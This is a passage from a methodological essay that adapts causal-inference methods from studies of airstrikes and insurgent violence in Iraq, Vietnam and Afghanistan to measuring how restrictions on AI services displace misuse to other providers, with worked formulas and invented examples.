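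Long policies are difficult because the weight is the product of the ratios for every period. Suppose each ratio is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, so that it averages 1. A 30-period window with 15 high ratios and 15 low ones gets a weight of 0.013, while one with 20 high and 10 low gets 3.2, about 240 times as much.

The simulations also qualify the theorem that estimated propensity scores are at least as good as the true ones in large samples. The table shows the plain estimator's variance with true scores divided by its variance with estimated scores, in series of 500 periods. Values above 1 mean that estimated scores gave the lower variance.

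| Length of policy | 3 strikes per period | 5 strikes per period | 7 strikes per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 1.24 | 1.41 | 1.08 |
| 3 periods | 1.09 | 1.24 | 1.06 |
| 7 periods | 1.07 | 1.08 | 0.54 |
| 30 periods | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Estimating the scores helped for policies of one or three periods but often hurt for longer ones, nearly doubling the variance in the worst case. Five hundred periods were too few for the large-sample result to hold.

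With plain IPW, the confidence intervals also contained the true value less often than they should unless the policy lasted only a few periods. The variance bound was high enough, but the researchers' estimate of it was too low when uncertainty was high. They reported good coverage for the Hájek intervals even with longer policies. However, Zhou and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, later wrote that coverage under the 2022 method "deteriorates quickly" as policies get longer.

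Zhou and colleagues tested a replacement on 500 simulated datasets, each with 500 periods. For policies of up to seven periods, its 95% intervals contained the true value more than 87% of the time. At worst, they missed it about one time in eight instead of the expected one in twenty.

In both sets of simulations, the propensity models included every factor that affected the strikes, which favoured the estimator. An analyst of access restrictions can't be sure that their model includes every relevant factor.

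### Airstrikes and insurgent attacks in Iraq

For the real war, Papadogeorgou and colleagues used declassified American records from February 2007 to July 2008. Their propensity model used 32 maps as predictors, including maps of population, geography, simulated bombing runs, and recent airstrikes, attacks and aid spending. Before weighting, 13 of the model's 35 coefficients were statistically significant, and after weighting none were. This suggests that the weights balanced the predictors, although uneven weights also make coefficients less precise, so they are harder to distinguish from zero.

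Raising the expected number of strikes from one a day to six made little difference to attacks over one or three days. After 7 or 30 days, attacks increased, mainly around Baghdad and along the roads to Mosul. With lagged interventions, attacks in Baghdad appeared to fall three days after an increase in strikes and to rise after seven.

The evidence of displacement comes from the policy that shifted airstrikes towards Baghdad without increasing their number. The policy had almost no effect when it lasted a week or less, apart from a small shift of small-arms attacks towards Mosul at seven days. After 30 days, attacks fell in Baghdad and rose around Mosul, especially attacks with small arms. The researchers call this "some evidence" that airstrikes can displace attacks by up to 400 kilometres, and they report a net increase in violence. In data from Baghdad and its suburbs alone, the policy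 would have looked successful. *Exhaustive adjustment-set selection and causal effects for distribution-valued outcomes* uses a method that assumes no spillover, but states that this assumption "would be untenable" for Iraq.

More strikes raised violence in Baghdad under the first policy and lowered it under the second. One possible explanation is that the first policy increased strikes everywhere in proportion, so insurgents had little to gain by moving, while the second made Baghdad more dangerous relative to Mosul, which gave them a reason to leave. If people who misuse AI respond in the same way, tightening access at one provider will displace more misuse than tightening it at all providers at once.

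Little independent evidence supports the 30-day result. The 469-day series contains only 15 non-overlapping 30-day windows, and the simulations were least reliable for policies of this length.

Hidden confounding could also overturn the findings. Papadogeorgou and colleagues calculated that their estimates were robust only if each day's estimated propensity score was within a factor of 1.12 of the true one. This margin is narrow because the score describes the day's whole pattern of strikes, so small errors multiply across strikes. On a day with five strikes, overestimating the intensity at each target by 2.3% is enough to reach that factor, even if the expected number of strikes is right. The researchers attribute part of this sensitivity to how hard sparse events are to model, and they say that firmer conclusions will need further analysis.

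### Later studies of Iraq, Vietnam and Afghanistan

In 2025, Mukaigawara and colleagues reanalysed data from the war in Iraq. They estimated that raising the number of strikes from one a day to between two and six, for 7 to 14 days, would add 7.5 to 26 small-arms attacks a day. For comparison, the records contain about 137 attacks of all kinds a day. The estimated increase was statistically significant for policies of 9 to 14 days with at least three strikes a day. These policies are longer than any in the simulations by Zhou and colleagues, which covered at most seven periods. The estimated increase in roadside bombings was significant only at about 14 days.

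Mukaigawara and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign that insurgents planned their retaliation to show that they could still fight. But a ten-day policy both allows more time for a response and adds ten times as many strikes as a one-day policy, so the effect may grow because strikes accumulate. Lagged policies can separate these explanations. Without them, an analyst of access restrictions might conclude that users need weeks to find another platform, when it actually took several restrictions in a row to make them leave.

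The 2025 study examined a shift of strikes towards cities without American bases rather than repeating the Baghdad test. This shift did not change attacks significantly, even after 14 days. The result neither confirms nor refutes the earlier finding, because the targets were different and the movement from Baghdad to Mosul was clear only after 30 days.

In a 2026 study of Vietnam and Afghanistan, the same group concludes that bombing displaced insurgent violence without suppressing it, which would mean a displacement ratio of about one or more. Retaliation emerged about a week after the strikes and was concentrated near rebel-controlled hamlets in Vietnam and near American bases in Afghanistan. The group found little or no evidence in these two wars or in Iraq that harm to civilians explained the response. For Iraq, they judged that harm mainly from satellite images because casualty records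 were incomplete.

Hidden confounding could distort all of these studies in the same direction, because commanders order strikes where they expect fighting. Agreement between the studies therefore does not rule out such confounding.

A study of American bombing in Vietnam used a different design. Planners targeted airstrikes with an algorithm that rounded its scores, so places with almost the same underlying score could have different chances of being bombed. Dell and Querubin used these rounding thresholds and found that bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity. This supports the conclusion that bombing did not suppress the insurgency. It provides less evidence about displacement because, according to Mukaigawara and colleagues, the study used a radius of 5 kilometres.

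### Where the effects were largest

A national average can hide large differences between places. Zhou and colleagues divided Iraq into 8,451 rectangles of about 9 by 8 kilometres and estimated the effect of a policy in each one. For each day, they regressed these effects on a characteristic of the rectangles, then averaged the coefficients over time. The characteristic must date from before the policy begins, because the strikes could change it.

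They chose American aid, which counterinsurgency theory expected to work together with airstrikes to reduce violence. In the estimates, however, when strikes increased sixfold for at least seven days, small-arms attacks rose more in districts that had received aid in the previous month than in districts that had not. The estimates for roadside bombs were too imprecise to tell whether aid made a difference.

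The evidence that the effect varied with the amount of aid per person was weaker. The estimated increase in attacks was largest at around $25 per person and smaller at higher amounts. But of six tests for this variation, covering two types of attack and three policy lengths, only one had a p-value below 0.05 (0.045).

The regression describes where strikes had larger effects, but these results do not show that aid provoked attacks or what would happen if a district received more aid. Officials may have sent money to districts where insurgents were already strong, in which case the regression would reflect the strength of the insurgency.

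Mukaigawara and colleagues used the same approach to compare areas with and without American bases, and found that intensified airstrikes led to more small-arms fire in areas with them. About 70% of the nationwide increase in small-arms attacks was within 10 kilometres of a major road. They see both results as signs that insurgents sought out American troops. However, attacks were already concentrated along roads, so the 70% figure alone doesn't show that strikes moved them there.

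For AI misuse, a similar regression could show whether displaced users favour services that are free, have weak identity checks or offer downloadable models. But with 20 cells instead of 8,451 rectangles, an analyst could examine only one or two characteristics at a time. The warning about aid would also apply, because services with weak identity checks probably differ from others in many ways.

### How records of AI misuse compare

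The war studies had much better data than anyone now has on access restrictions.

| | Airstrikes in Iraq | Access restrictions on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of treatments | 2,246 to 3,159, about five or six a day | A few dated steps in each of the 2026 episodes |
| Length of record | 499 days | 104 periods in two years of weekly data |
| Precision of location | Typically ten metres | Provider and product known, but users can disguise their region |
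| Who records the outcomes | The American military, throughout the country | Each provider for its own service, and often nobody for models that users run themselves |

The three Iraq papers give different totals for the number of strikes (2,246, 2,446 and 3,159), although all use Air Force records for roughly the same dates. They may have used different rules for what counts as one strike. An analyst of access restrictions would also need such a rule, because a provider's campaign against a fraud ring could count as one action or as thousands of account suspensions.

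The daily number of strikes also varied a great deal. Zhou and colleagues compared levels of one and six strikes a day, which they report are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the actual daily counts. Days with as few or as many strikes as the policies required were therefore common. The closest equivalent among access restrictions is probably account suspensions, which a large provider may carry out every day in varying numbers.

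Two years of weekly records would contain about half as many periods as the shortest series in the simulations, and reaching 500 weeks would take almost ten years. Daily records would provide more periods and could reveal changes that weekly totals hide. If attacks in Baghdad really fell after three days and rose after seven, a weekly total could have combined the two. Someone who loses access to an AI tool might likewise stop for a few days before finding another.

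The greatest difference is who keeps the records. The American military recorded attacks on its own and allied forces across Iraq, so attacks that shifted from Baghdad to Mosul stayed in the same database. An AI provider's logs don't record misuse that moves to another company's model. The Iraq records had a similar gap, because they would have shown a fall in violence if insurgents had switched from attacking soldiers to attacking civilians.

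## Restrictions that are rare, permanent or made in response to misuse

The Iraq studies examined what would happen if commanders ordered more or fewer of the strikes they were already ordering almost every day. Many access restrictions happen only once and stay in force, so the estimator has almost nothing to compare them with. Providers also tend to impose restrictions when they see or expect misuse, which can make the comparison misleading.

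### A block that happens once

Suppose a provider blocks image editing in week 60 of a 104-week record and never lifts the block. From week 61 on, the probability of an unrestricted week is zero, so the record has no data on what misuse would have been without the block in those weeks. Overlap fails for any policy that would sometimes leave the feature open in that period. The 59 earlier weeks do show misuse without the block, but relying on them means returning to a before-and-after comparison, since they come from a different time, with other models on the market.

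Coding the block as a single action doesn't help much, because half of the total weight then rests on one week. A model fitted to the first 60 weeks would put the weekly probability of a block at 1/60. Under a policy that imposes the block with probability 0.5, week 60, the week of the block, gets a weight of 0.5 × 60 = 30. The other 59 weeks get about 0.51 each, which also adds up to 30. If a rival launched a new image generator in week 60, the estimated effect of the block would include the resulting change in misuse.

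Permanent blocks also tend to come with advance notice. *Natural Disasters and the Nonprofit Sector* states the standard assumption that outcomes don't depend on future treatments, and notes that it fails when people change their behaviour because they expect a treatment. If a provider announces a block a month ahead, some users may rush to make images before it starts, so misuse would change before the block's recorded date. An analyst can avoid this problem by dating the restriction from its announcement.

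Kresin and colleagues study a treatment that begins on a single date. They need a model of how events arise to estimate what would have happened under allocations that the data can't show, and they assume that the model stays valid when the treatment changes. Someone analyzing a permanent block would have to make a similar assumption about misuse.

### How fast the weights grow

Even when restrictions recur, a policy can differ too much from what providers actually do. Suppose providers together take an average of $m$ tightening actions a week, and the number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. A policy raises the average to $c$ and leaves the shares of the different cells unchanged. A week with $k$ actions then gets the weight

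$$r(k)=\left(\frac{c}{m}\right)^k e^{-(c-m)}$$

If the policy doubles the average from 2 to 4, a week without any action gets a weight of 0.14, a week with five actions gets 4.3 and a week with ten gets 139. The average weight is 1, but the average squared weight is

$$\mathbb{E}[r^2]=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-m}m^k}{k!}\left(\frac{c}{m}\right)^{2k}e^{-2(c-m)}=e^{(c-m)^2/m}$$

For a policy lasting $L$ weeks, the weight is a product of $L$ such ratios. If the weekly counts are independent, the average of the squared weight is $e^{L(c-m)^2/m}$.

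The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted periods that would give about the same precision as the weighted record. It is calculated as $(\sum_t\zeta_t)^2/\sum_t\zeta_t^2$, which in a long record is approximately the number of periods divided by the average squared weight. The table shows the effective sample size of a 500-week record when the actual average is 2 actions a week.

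| New average | Policy lasts 1 week | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 actions a week | 441 | 389 | 303 |
| 3 actions a week | 303 | 184 | 68 |
| 4 actions a week | 68 | 9 | fewer than 1 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic for the longer policies, because overlapping windows share most of their restrictions and don't provide separate evidence.

The entry "fewer than 1" means that 500 weeks are far too few for the large-sample theory to apply. A four-week window would contain 16 actions on average under the doubled policy, but the average in the actual record is 8, and only about 4 windows in 500 would have 16 or more. An analyst who calculated the effective sample size from the observed weights would probably get a higher number, because the rare windows with the largest weights would be missing from the data. A moderate effective sample size therefore doesn't prove that overlap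 is good.

The effective sample size can also be misleading when restrictions are rare. If providers acted only 10 times in 500 weeks, doubling that rate for a week would leave an effective sample size of 490. The weights barely vary because almost every week has no action, both under the policy and in the actual record. But all the evidence about the effect of an action comes from those 10 weeks.

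Strictly speaking, bounded overlap fails whenever $c$ is larger than $m$, because $r(k)$ grows without limit as $k$ increases. The Poisson policies in the Iraq study have the same problem wherever they raise the intensity of strikes above the fitted intensity. Capping the number of actions solves this. If the doubled policy never allows more than eight actions a week, the largest weekly weight is about 35. A policy that reduces the number of actions needs no cap. If it lowers the rate from 2 actions a week to 1, the weight is at most about 2.7.

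The average of 2 also hides variation between weeks. The propensity score depends on the recorded history, and a provider that responds to misuse will act less often when misuse is low. If the expected number of actions in a calm week is 0.5, the average squared weight under a policy that sets it to 4 is more than 40 billion for that week alone. Policies defined relative to each week's probability avoid such extreme weights.

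### Policies that the data can support

The simplest remedy is to make the change smaller. Raising the average from 2 to 2.5 actions instead of to 4 cuts the increase to a quarter, and the effect on misuse also falls to a quarter if it is proportional to the number of actions. But for a one-week policy compared with the provider's actual behaviour, the standard error falls to about a seventh, so the smaller effect is easier to distinguish from zero, as long as most of the variation in misuse has other causes. However, misuse may not change in proportion to the number of actions. If users put up with small increases in strictness and leave only after a crackdown, the estimate is a poor guide to a crackdown's effect.

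Policies should also stay within the range of past behaviour. Mukaigawara and colleagues wanted to study strikes on Baghdad, but their 2006 baseline averaged only 0.02 strikes a day in the city. They designed a policy with four a day because that many had occurred there in 2007. This makes the policy possible, but it doesn't guarantee moderate weights, because a level that occurred on a few bad days can still be very unlikely on an ordinary one.

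Intervening on one provider preserves a much larger effective sample than intervening on all of them. Suppose five providers each take 0.4 actions a week on average, for the same total of 2. Doubling the rate at all five leaves 68 effective periods out of 500 for a one-week policy and fewer than one for a four-week policy. Doubling it at only one provider, while the others keep their actual probabilities, leaves 335 and 101 respectively. However, the resulting displacement ratio would probably overstate displacement for a regulator planning to bind all five.

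Some restrictions recur often enough to study by themselves. A provider may suspend accounts in batches every week, or adjust the score above which its filter refuses a prompt. If that threshold is normally distributed around its average, raising the average by half a standard deviation for one week reduces the effective sample size by only 22%. But users are less likely to notice a small change in a threshold than the removal of a feature, so estimates from small changes would probably understate how many people go elsewhere after a ban.

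Outages show what happens when a service disappears, and access returns afterwards, as it did when Anthropic restored its two models in July 2026. Technical failures usually have little to do with misuse, which removes much of the confounding. But most outages are short, and people who expect a service to be back within hours have little reason to look for another. An outage caused by heavy demand can also be confounded if whatever drove the demand increased misuse too.

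### Restrictions assigned by lot

A provider can create overlap deliberately, for example by tossing a coin every Monday to decide whether its filter will be normal or strict that week. The propensity score is then known to be 0.5, and nothing that affects misuse can influence the decision as long as staff follow the result.

Policies that span many weeks are difficult to evaluate even when a coin toss decides each week's restriction. Ten weekly tosses have 1,024 possible sequences of results. In *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, Kennedy (2017) calculates that a trial with ten such steps would need nearly 12,000 patients to keep the chance of missing any sequence below 1%. A provider with a two-year record has only 95 ten-week windows, and they overlap.

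Tossing the coin less often helps with this. With weekly tosses, only about 6 of the 101 four-week windows in two years would be strict throughout. If the provider tosses once every four weeks, about 13 of the 26 blocks would be. However, the provider gets fewer independent draws, and the previous block may still affect the first week of each new one.

Each coin flip should set the filter for the whole service instead of for individual users. In an ordinary product test, half of the users would get the strict filter and half the normal one. A user with the strict filter could borrow an account from someone without it, and rival platforms generally couldn't tell which of their new users came from which group. Switching the filter for the whole service produces changes over time that should be visible in the rivals' own counts, if they keep any.

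The main objection to such a design is ethical, because in a week with the normal filter people will suffer misuse that the strict filter would have stopped. No provider could justify this for sexual images of children. Randomising between two settings is easier to defend when the provider considers them equally acceptable, for example because the stricter one also blocks a lot of legitimate work. A provider could also choose a random starting date for a restriction that it will introduce anyway, but that gives only one random draw, not a series.

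As a compromise, the provider can randomise only occasionally. If it follows its own judgement in 80% of weeks, chosen at random, and tosses a coin to choose the setting in the rest, each setting has a probability of at least 0.1 every week. No weekly weight can then exceed 10, whatever the policy. The provider must keep the draws secret beforehand, because users who know that the strict filter will be off next week can wait until then.

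### Multiplying the odds of a restriction

Without randomisation, an analyst can fall back on policies that multiply the odds of a restriction by a constant. Kennedy, who calls them incremental propensity score interventions, writes the constant as $\delta$, so that a probability $\pi$ becomes

$$q=\frac{\delta\pi}{\delta\pi+1-\pi}$$

With $\delta=1.5$, a restriction that had a 50% chance in a given week gets a 60% chance, and one that had a 5% chance gets 7.3%. If $\delta$ is below 1, restrictions become less likely. An analyst can calculate expected misuse for many values of $\delta$ and plot the results as a single curve from lax to strict, however many weeks the policy lasts. One curve for the restricted cell and another for all other cells would show how displacement changes as access tightens.

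The weights stay moderate because the policy changes extreme probabilities very little. For one provider making a yes-or-no decision each week, the average squared weight is at most $(1+\delta)^2/(4\delta)$ per week, which is 1.125 when the odds double. With 500 periods, the effective sample size is therefore at least 312 for a four-week policy and at least 122 for a twelve-week policy. These policies differ most from fixed policies over long periods. Bonvini, McClean and colleagues (2021) point out in *Incremental causal effects* that the usual overlap condition is more likely to fail when there are many time points.

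The method avoids the overlap condition by leaving probabilities of zero and one unchanged. If a provider has never required identity checks and never would have, the odds are zero, and multiplying them by any $\delta$ still gives zero. After a permanent block, the probability of restriction is one. Even a very large $\delta$ adds restrictions only in weeks when they already had some chance of happening. Incremental effects therefore contain no information about restrictions that nobody has tried.

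A flat curve can mean either that restrictions don't change misuse or that the policy hardly changes the number of restrictions. If the weekly probability of a block is 0.2%, multiplying the odds by 5 raises it to about 1%, or about one block every two years. An analyst should show the expected number of restrictions next to the curve so that readers can tell the difference.

Kennedy describes these effects as "more descriptive than prescriptive". A regulator can order a company to suspend accounts that break certain rules, but can't order it to multiply its odds of suspending them. The policy also depends on the actual probabilities, so an analyst with a wrong propensity model gets the weights wrong and misdescribes the policy too. Many modern estimators are doubly robust, meaning they remain correct if either the treatment model or the outcome model is right. Kennedy notes that this is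 impossible for incremental effects.

Kennedy's theory also assumes many independent units whose treatments don't affect one another. Cells don't meet this assumption, so an analyst would take only the shifted probabilities from the theory and use them in the estimator for a single series. Mukaigawara and colleagues combined the two approaches in a similar way to study whether harm to civilians explained later attacks. They multiplied the odds that an airstrike would hit particular kinds of target by 1.5, 2 and 2.5.

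A recent extension handles a choice between several measures. De Aguas (2025), in *Interpolated Stochastic Interventions Based on Propensity Scores, Target Policies and Treatment-Specific Costs*, adds a target policy $\nu$, which describes how often each option should ideally occur, and a cost $c(a)$ of switching a unit to option $a$. Two families of policies result. The one that starts from actual behaviour has probabilities

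$$\pi_\theta(a)\propto\pi(a)\left[\sum_b\nu(b)e^{-\theta c(b)}+\nu(a)\left(1-e^{-\theta c(a)}\right)\right]$$

where $\theta$ controls the size of the change. With two options, a cost of one and a target that always treats, this multiplies the odds by $e^\theta$, which is Kennedy's intervention.

Suppose a provider leaves its rules unchanged in 70% of weeks, tightens its filter in 25% and suspends accounts in 5%. A regulator's target for the same three options is 20%, 50% and 30%. If all options have a positive cost, then as $\theta$ grows the formula approaches the product of the two sets of probabilities, rescaled to sum to 100%, which is about 50%, 45% and 5%. Suspensions stay rare because the provider rarely uses them, and they would have zero probability if it never used them. The other family starts from the regulator's target, so it is closer to what the regulator wants to know, but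 every option in the target must have had a real chance of occurring.

Switching costs can make a more expensive option more likely. Suppose two options each have a probability of 50% under both actual behaviour and the target, and switching to them costs 1 and 3 respectively. At $\theta=1$, the family that starts from actual behaviour raises the probability of the more expensive option to 57%, because units that already have that option avoid the penalty for switching to it. The family that starts from the target lowers it to 43%. A regulator hoping to limit expensive restrictions would therefore want the second family, although overlap is harder to achieve for it.

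In simulations with 1,000 independent units, de Aguas found that a bias-corrected estimator had almost no bias for the family based on actual behaviour when both models were right. The typical error was more than three times as large for the family based on the target. De Aguas also applied the method to 8,609 Norwegian children with ADHD and estimated that shifts towards medication would improve their test scores by less than one point. The theory covers a single treatment decision for each independent unit, so analysts would need new proofs before using it on a series of restrictions that influence one another.

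### Why providers tighten when they do

Good overlap doesn't help if the propensity model leaves out the reasons a provider expects misuse, such as a confidential tip or an approaching election. In the following invented example, provider A receives warnings in half the weeks, and the analyst has no record of them.

| Private warning | A's filter | Weeks | Misuse on A per week | Misuse on B per week |
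|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Strict | 3 | 60 | 45 |
| Yes | Normal | 1 | 80 | 40 |
| No | Strict | 1 | 40 | 25 |
| No | Normal | 3 | 60 | 20 |

The strict filter removes 20 events from A and adds 5 to B, with or without a warning. The true displacement ratio is 0.25, and the net effect is 15 fewer events. An analyst who doesn't know about the warnings sees a strict filter in four of eight weeks and estimates its probability at 0.5 every week. The analyst then compares an always-strict policy with a never-strict one and finds 10 fewer events on A and 15 more on B. The displacement ratio therefore appears to be 1.5, and the restriction seems to increase total misuse.

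When a hidden factor raises misuse everywhere and also makes a restriction more likely, the analyst underestimates the fall in misuse on the restricted platform and overestimates the rise elsewhere, and both errors make displacement look larger than it is.

A rival's new model causes a different error. Suppose A tightens its filter in the same week that B launches a much better image generator, perhaps because A expects attention to shift to B. Some of A's users would have moved to B for better pictures even without the tighter filter, so the analyst would overestimate both the fall on A and the rise on B that the filter caused. The effect on the displacement ratio depends on which error is larger. Launch dates are public, so an analyst can include them in the propensity model. But if A tightens only when rivals launch something, there are no comparison weeks, and the overlap problem returns.

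Press coverage is also easy to measure but harder to use correctly. A scandal can lead a provider to restrict a capability while also making more people aware of it, so coverage before a restriction belongs in the model for that restriction. Later coverage may be a result of the restriction and, like later misuse, belongs only in the model for later restrictions.

Several providers may also act together, for instance after the same warning from a regulator. Suppose providers A and B each tighten access in 20% of weeks, and both do so in 18% of weeks. A then tightens alone in 2% of weeks. If each acted independently with probability 0.2, A would tighten alone in 16% of weeks, so to estimate the effect of that policy, the analyst should give these weeks a weight of 16/2 = 8. An analyst who wrongly assumes that the providers already decide independently would give them a weight of 1. Users refused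 by A could still go to B in these weeks, so the mistake would hide displacement.

If a provider restricts access because of a tip about a future campaign, testing whether the weights balance earlier misuse may not reveal the tip, because it may not be reflected in past misuse. Only the provider's record of why it acted could reveal it.

### Bounding the effect of hidden causes

An analyst who suspects a hidden cause can calculate how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Papadogeorgou and colleagues adapted a method by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum for this purpose. Let $e_t$ be the estimated propensity score of the restrictions in week $t$ and $e_t^*$ the true score, which also takes the hidden cause into account. The method assumes that

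$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\le\rho_t=\frac{e_t(W_t)}{e_t^*(W_t)}\le\Gamma$$

With $\Gamma=1$, there is no hidden confounding. With $\Gamma=2$, the estimated score can be anywhere from half to twice the true one. In the example with private warnings, the analyst estimates 0.5 when the true probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, so $\Gamma$ is 2 because 0.5 is twice 0.25.

The correct weight for a week is $\rho_t$ times the estimated weight $\zeta_t$. Nobody knows the individual values of $\rho_t$, so the method looks for the values within the limits that make the Hájek estimate

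$$\frac{\sum_t\rho_t\zeta_tN_B(Y_t)}{\sum_t\rho_t\zeta_t}$$

as large or as small as possible. This is awkward to solve directly because $\rho_t$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Papadogeorgou and colleagues replace it with $\rho_t^*=\kappa\rho_t$, where $\kappa$ is chosen to make the denominator equal to one. The problem then becomes a linear programme, which standard software can solve quickly even for long records:

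$$\text{maximise }\sum_t\rho_t^*\zeta_tN_B(Y_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{\kappa}{\Gamma}\le\rho_t^*\le\Gamma\kappa,\quad\sum_t\rho_t^*\zeta_t=1,\quad\kappa\ge0$$

The solution that maximises the estimate multiplies the weights of weeks with misuse above a certain level by $\Gamma$ and divides the others by $\Gamma$. Minimising the estimate gives the lower limit. For the effect of a stricter policy compared with a looser one, the upper bound is the highest estimate for the stricter policy minus the lowest for the looser one. The lower bound is the lowest estimate for the stricter policy minus the highest for the looser one.

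For the example with private warnings, the bounds are as follows.

| Γ | Effect on A | Effect on B | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | +15 | +5 |
| 1.12 | −11.8 to −8.4 | +13.2 to +16.6 | +1.4 to +8.2 |
| 1.5 | −17.1 to −5.2 | +7.9 to +19.8 | −9.3 to +14.7 |
| 2 | −22.9 to −3.1 | +2.1 to +21.9 | −20.7 to +18.8 |
| True effect | −20 | +5 | −15 |

The conclusion that some misuse moved to B holds for $\Gamma$ up to about 2.2. The false conclusion that the restriction increased total misuse holds only up to about 1.17. An analyst should calculate separate bounds for the restricted cell, the other cells and the total, because conclusions about them may not be equally robust.

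When $\Gamma$ is 2, dividing the extreme values for B by those for A would put the displacement ratio between 0.09 and 7.1. This range is wider than necessary, because each extreme may require different values of $\rho_t$ for the same week, even though the true propensity score is the same for every platform. The bounds for a single effect can also be too wide, because the method may use different values of $\rho_t$ for the stricter and looser policies. A result that is robust up to some $\Gamma$ may therefore be robust beyond it.

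The difficult part is deciding which $\Gamma$ is plausible. Papadogeorgou and colleagues warn against comparing values of $\Gamma$ from maps of events with values from ordinary studies. Their limit of 1.12 for Iraq applied to whole patterns of strikes and would be very low for a single provider's yes-or-no choice. Errors also multiply over time, so if each weekly score may be off by a factor of 1.12, the weight for a four-week policy may be off by 1.57.

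An analyst can roughly estimate how much a hidden variable could matter by leaving out a recorded one, such as press coverage, and estimating the propensity scores again. If some scores change by a factor of 1.5, a hidden variable of similar importance could change them as much, and a result that fails when the scores are off by a factor of 1.2 deserves little confidence. This is only a guide, because a provider may keep its most important reasons for a restriction confidential. The bounds also don't include random error, so a short record adds uncertainty.

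## Methods that specify how misuse spills over

Weighting whole weeks requires no assumption about where displaced misuse goes, but it does require repeated restrictions. An analyst who can say in advance which cells a restriction might affect can learn from far fewer restrictions, sometimes just one, because the remaining cells show what would have happened without the restriction.

An invented example shows how a wrong guess can distort the estimate. Seven platforms, including image generator A, each have 1,000 misuse events a week when A tightens access. Without the restriction, each platform would have 50 fewer events the next week because a craze is fading. The restriction removes another 400 events from A. Of these, 100 move to each of two rival image generators, and 20 move to each of four other services that the analyst believes are unaffected. The remaining 120 stop. The true displacement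 ratio is 280/400, or 0.7, and the net effect is 120 fewer events.

### Near and far comparison groups

Difference-in-differences subtracts the average change in misuse on unrestricted platforms from the change on A. The platforms may start at different levels, but the method assumes that misuse would have changed by the same amount on all of them without the restriction. In the example, misuse falls by 450 on A, rises by 50 on each of the two rivals and falls by 30 on each of the other four platforms. The average change on the six unrestricted platforms is about −3, so the estimated effect on A is −447, while the true effect is −400. Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, shows that this error equals the average spillover onto the comparison group.

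Butts' remedy is to separate the units that spillover could reach from those too far away, and to estimate the general trend from the far units only. The analyst must choose a maximum distance but doesn't need to know how spillover changes within it. Dividing the near units into rings, such as 0–20, 20–40 and 40–60 miles, also shows where the effect fades. Distance can be economic or social as well as geographic, so for AI it could depend on the share of A's users who have an account on another platform.

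Butts gives the example of American Empowerment Zones, which offered businesses incentives to locate in poor neighbourhoods. One study compared the zones with neighbourhoods whose applications had failed, most of them far away, and found a significant fall in poverty. Another compared the zones with areas within 1,000 feet of them and found no significant effect. Both results make sense if the areas just outside the zones benefited too.

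According to Butts, a maximum distance that is somewhat too short still removes most of the bias, since effects usually fade with distance. In the example, treating the two rivals as near and the other four services as far gives an effect on A of −420, which is closer to the truth than −447. But the analyst mistakes the 20 extra events on each far service for part of the general trend. The rivals therefore seem to gain only 80 events each, and the far services none. The displacement ratio appears to be 160/420, or 0.38, and the net effect appears to be 260 fewer events, more than twice the true reduction.

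If each far platform gains an average of $s$ events that the analyst overlooks, the estimated net effect is too favourable by $s$ times the total number of platforms, because the error enters once for A, once for each rival and once for each far platform. Here that is 20 × 7 = 140. With 50 far platforms instead of four, overlooking just 5 events on each would produce an error of 265. The estimated reduction of 260 would disappear only if the far platforms had gained more than 260/7, or about 37, events each. An analyst can publish this figure and let readers judge whether so much unnoticed displacement is plausible.

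### Synthetic controls and forecasts

If no platform has followed the same trend as A, an analyst can build a synthetic control, a weighted average of other platforms whose misuse closely matched A's before the restriction. The study of Italy's ChatGPT block did this with other countries. A close match can be a problem when measuring displacement, however, because the platforms that tracked A best probably have similar users and tools, so displaced users are likely to go there.

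If the two rivals make up 80% of the synthetic control in the example and the other four services make up the rest, misuse on the synthetic control rises by 34. The estimated effect on A is then −484, which is worse than the estimate from the simple average. Leaving the rivals out gives −420 again. Regional comparisons have a similar problem, because an Italian who connects through a French server may appear in a provider's logs as a French user.

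When every platform might be affected, an analyst can use each platform's own past to forecast what it would have done without the restriction. Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026), in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, show that good forecasts can identify a policy's total effect without assuming how spillover travels. The analyst needs to specify how it travels only to divide the effect by type of exposure, for example between rivals of A and other services.

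Celli and colleagues compared the two approaches by simulating spillover between neighbouring American counties after 200 of them received a treatment. They then analysed the data as if exposure depended on distance (30 or 60 kilometres) instead of shared borders. This mistake put some affected counties in the comparison group, which was meant to be unaffected, but it did not change the forecast for each county. Celli and colleagues also reanalysed car thefts in Buenos Aires after a 1994 bombing led police to guard certain blocks. Thieves could have moved to nearby blocks or avoided the whole area, so it was hard to tell which blocks were unaffected. Celli and colleagues conclude that comparison groups are informative when some units are credibly unaffected, and that forecasts are useful, at least in the short term, when the pattern of spillover is uncertain.

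An analyst who uses forecasts doesn't need an unaffected platform, but does need platforms whose misuse is predictable. In the example, forecasts that anticipate the fall of 50 events on each platform give the correct effects. Forecasts that miss the end of the craze and predict 1,000 events everywhere put the net effect at 470 fewer events, because each of the seven forecasts is 50 too high. A new model can change the trend on several platforms in the same week, so an estimate for the first fortnight after a restriction is more credible than one for the first year. An analyst can test the forecasts on earlier weeks when access didn't change.

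### Groups that do not affect one another

Partial interference is the assumption that spillover can take any form within a group, such as a village or household, but never crosses into another group. As *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) explains, Hudgens and Halloran (2008) used this assumption to study spillover without knowing who affects whom. Their design randomly assigns the share of each group that will receive the treatment, then randomly picks the individuals.

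For AI, the groups could be countries and the individuals could be platforms. Let $\bar Y(0;\alpha)$ be the average misuse on an unrestricted platform in a country that restricts a share $\alpha$ of its platforms, and let $\bar Y(1;\alpha)$ be the average on a restricted platform there. $\bar Y(\alpha)$ is the average over both kinds. The table applies the vaccination definitions from *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* to invented figures for countries that restrict no platforms ($\alpha=0$) or half of them ($\alpha'=0.5$). Positive numbers mean less misuse.

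| Effect | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | $\bar Y(0;\alpha')-\bar Y(1;\alpha')$ | 120 − 50 = 70 |
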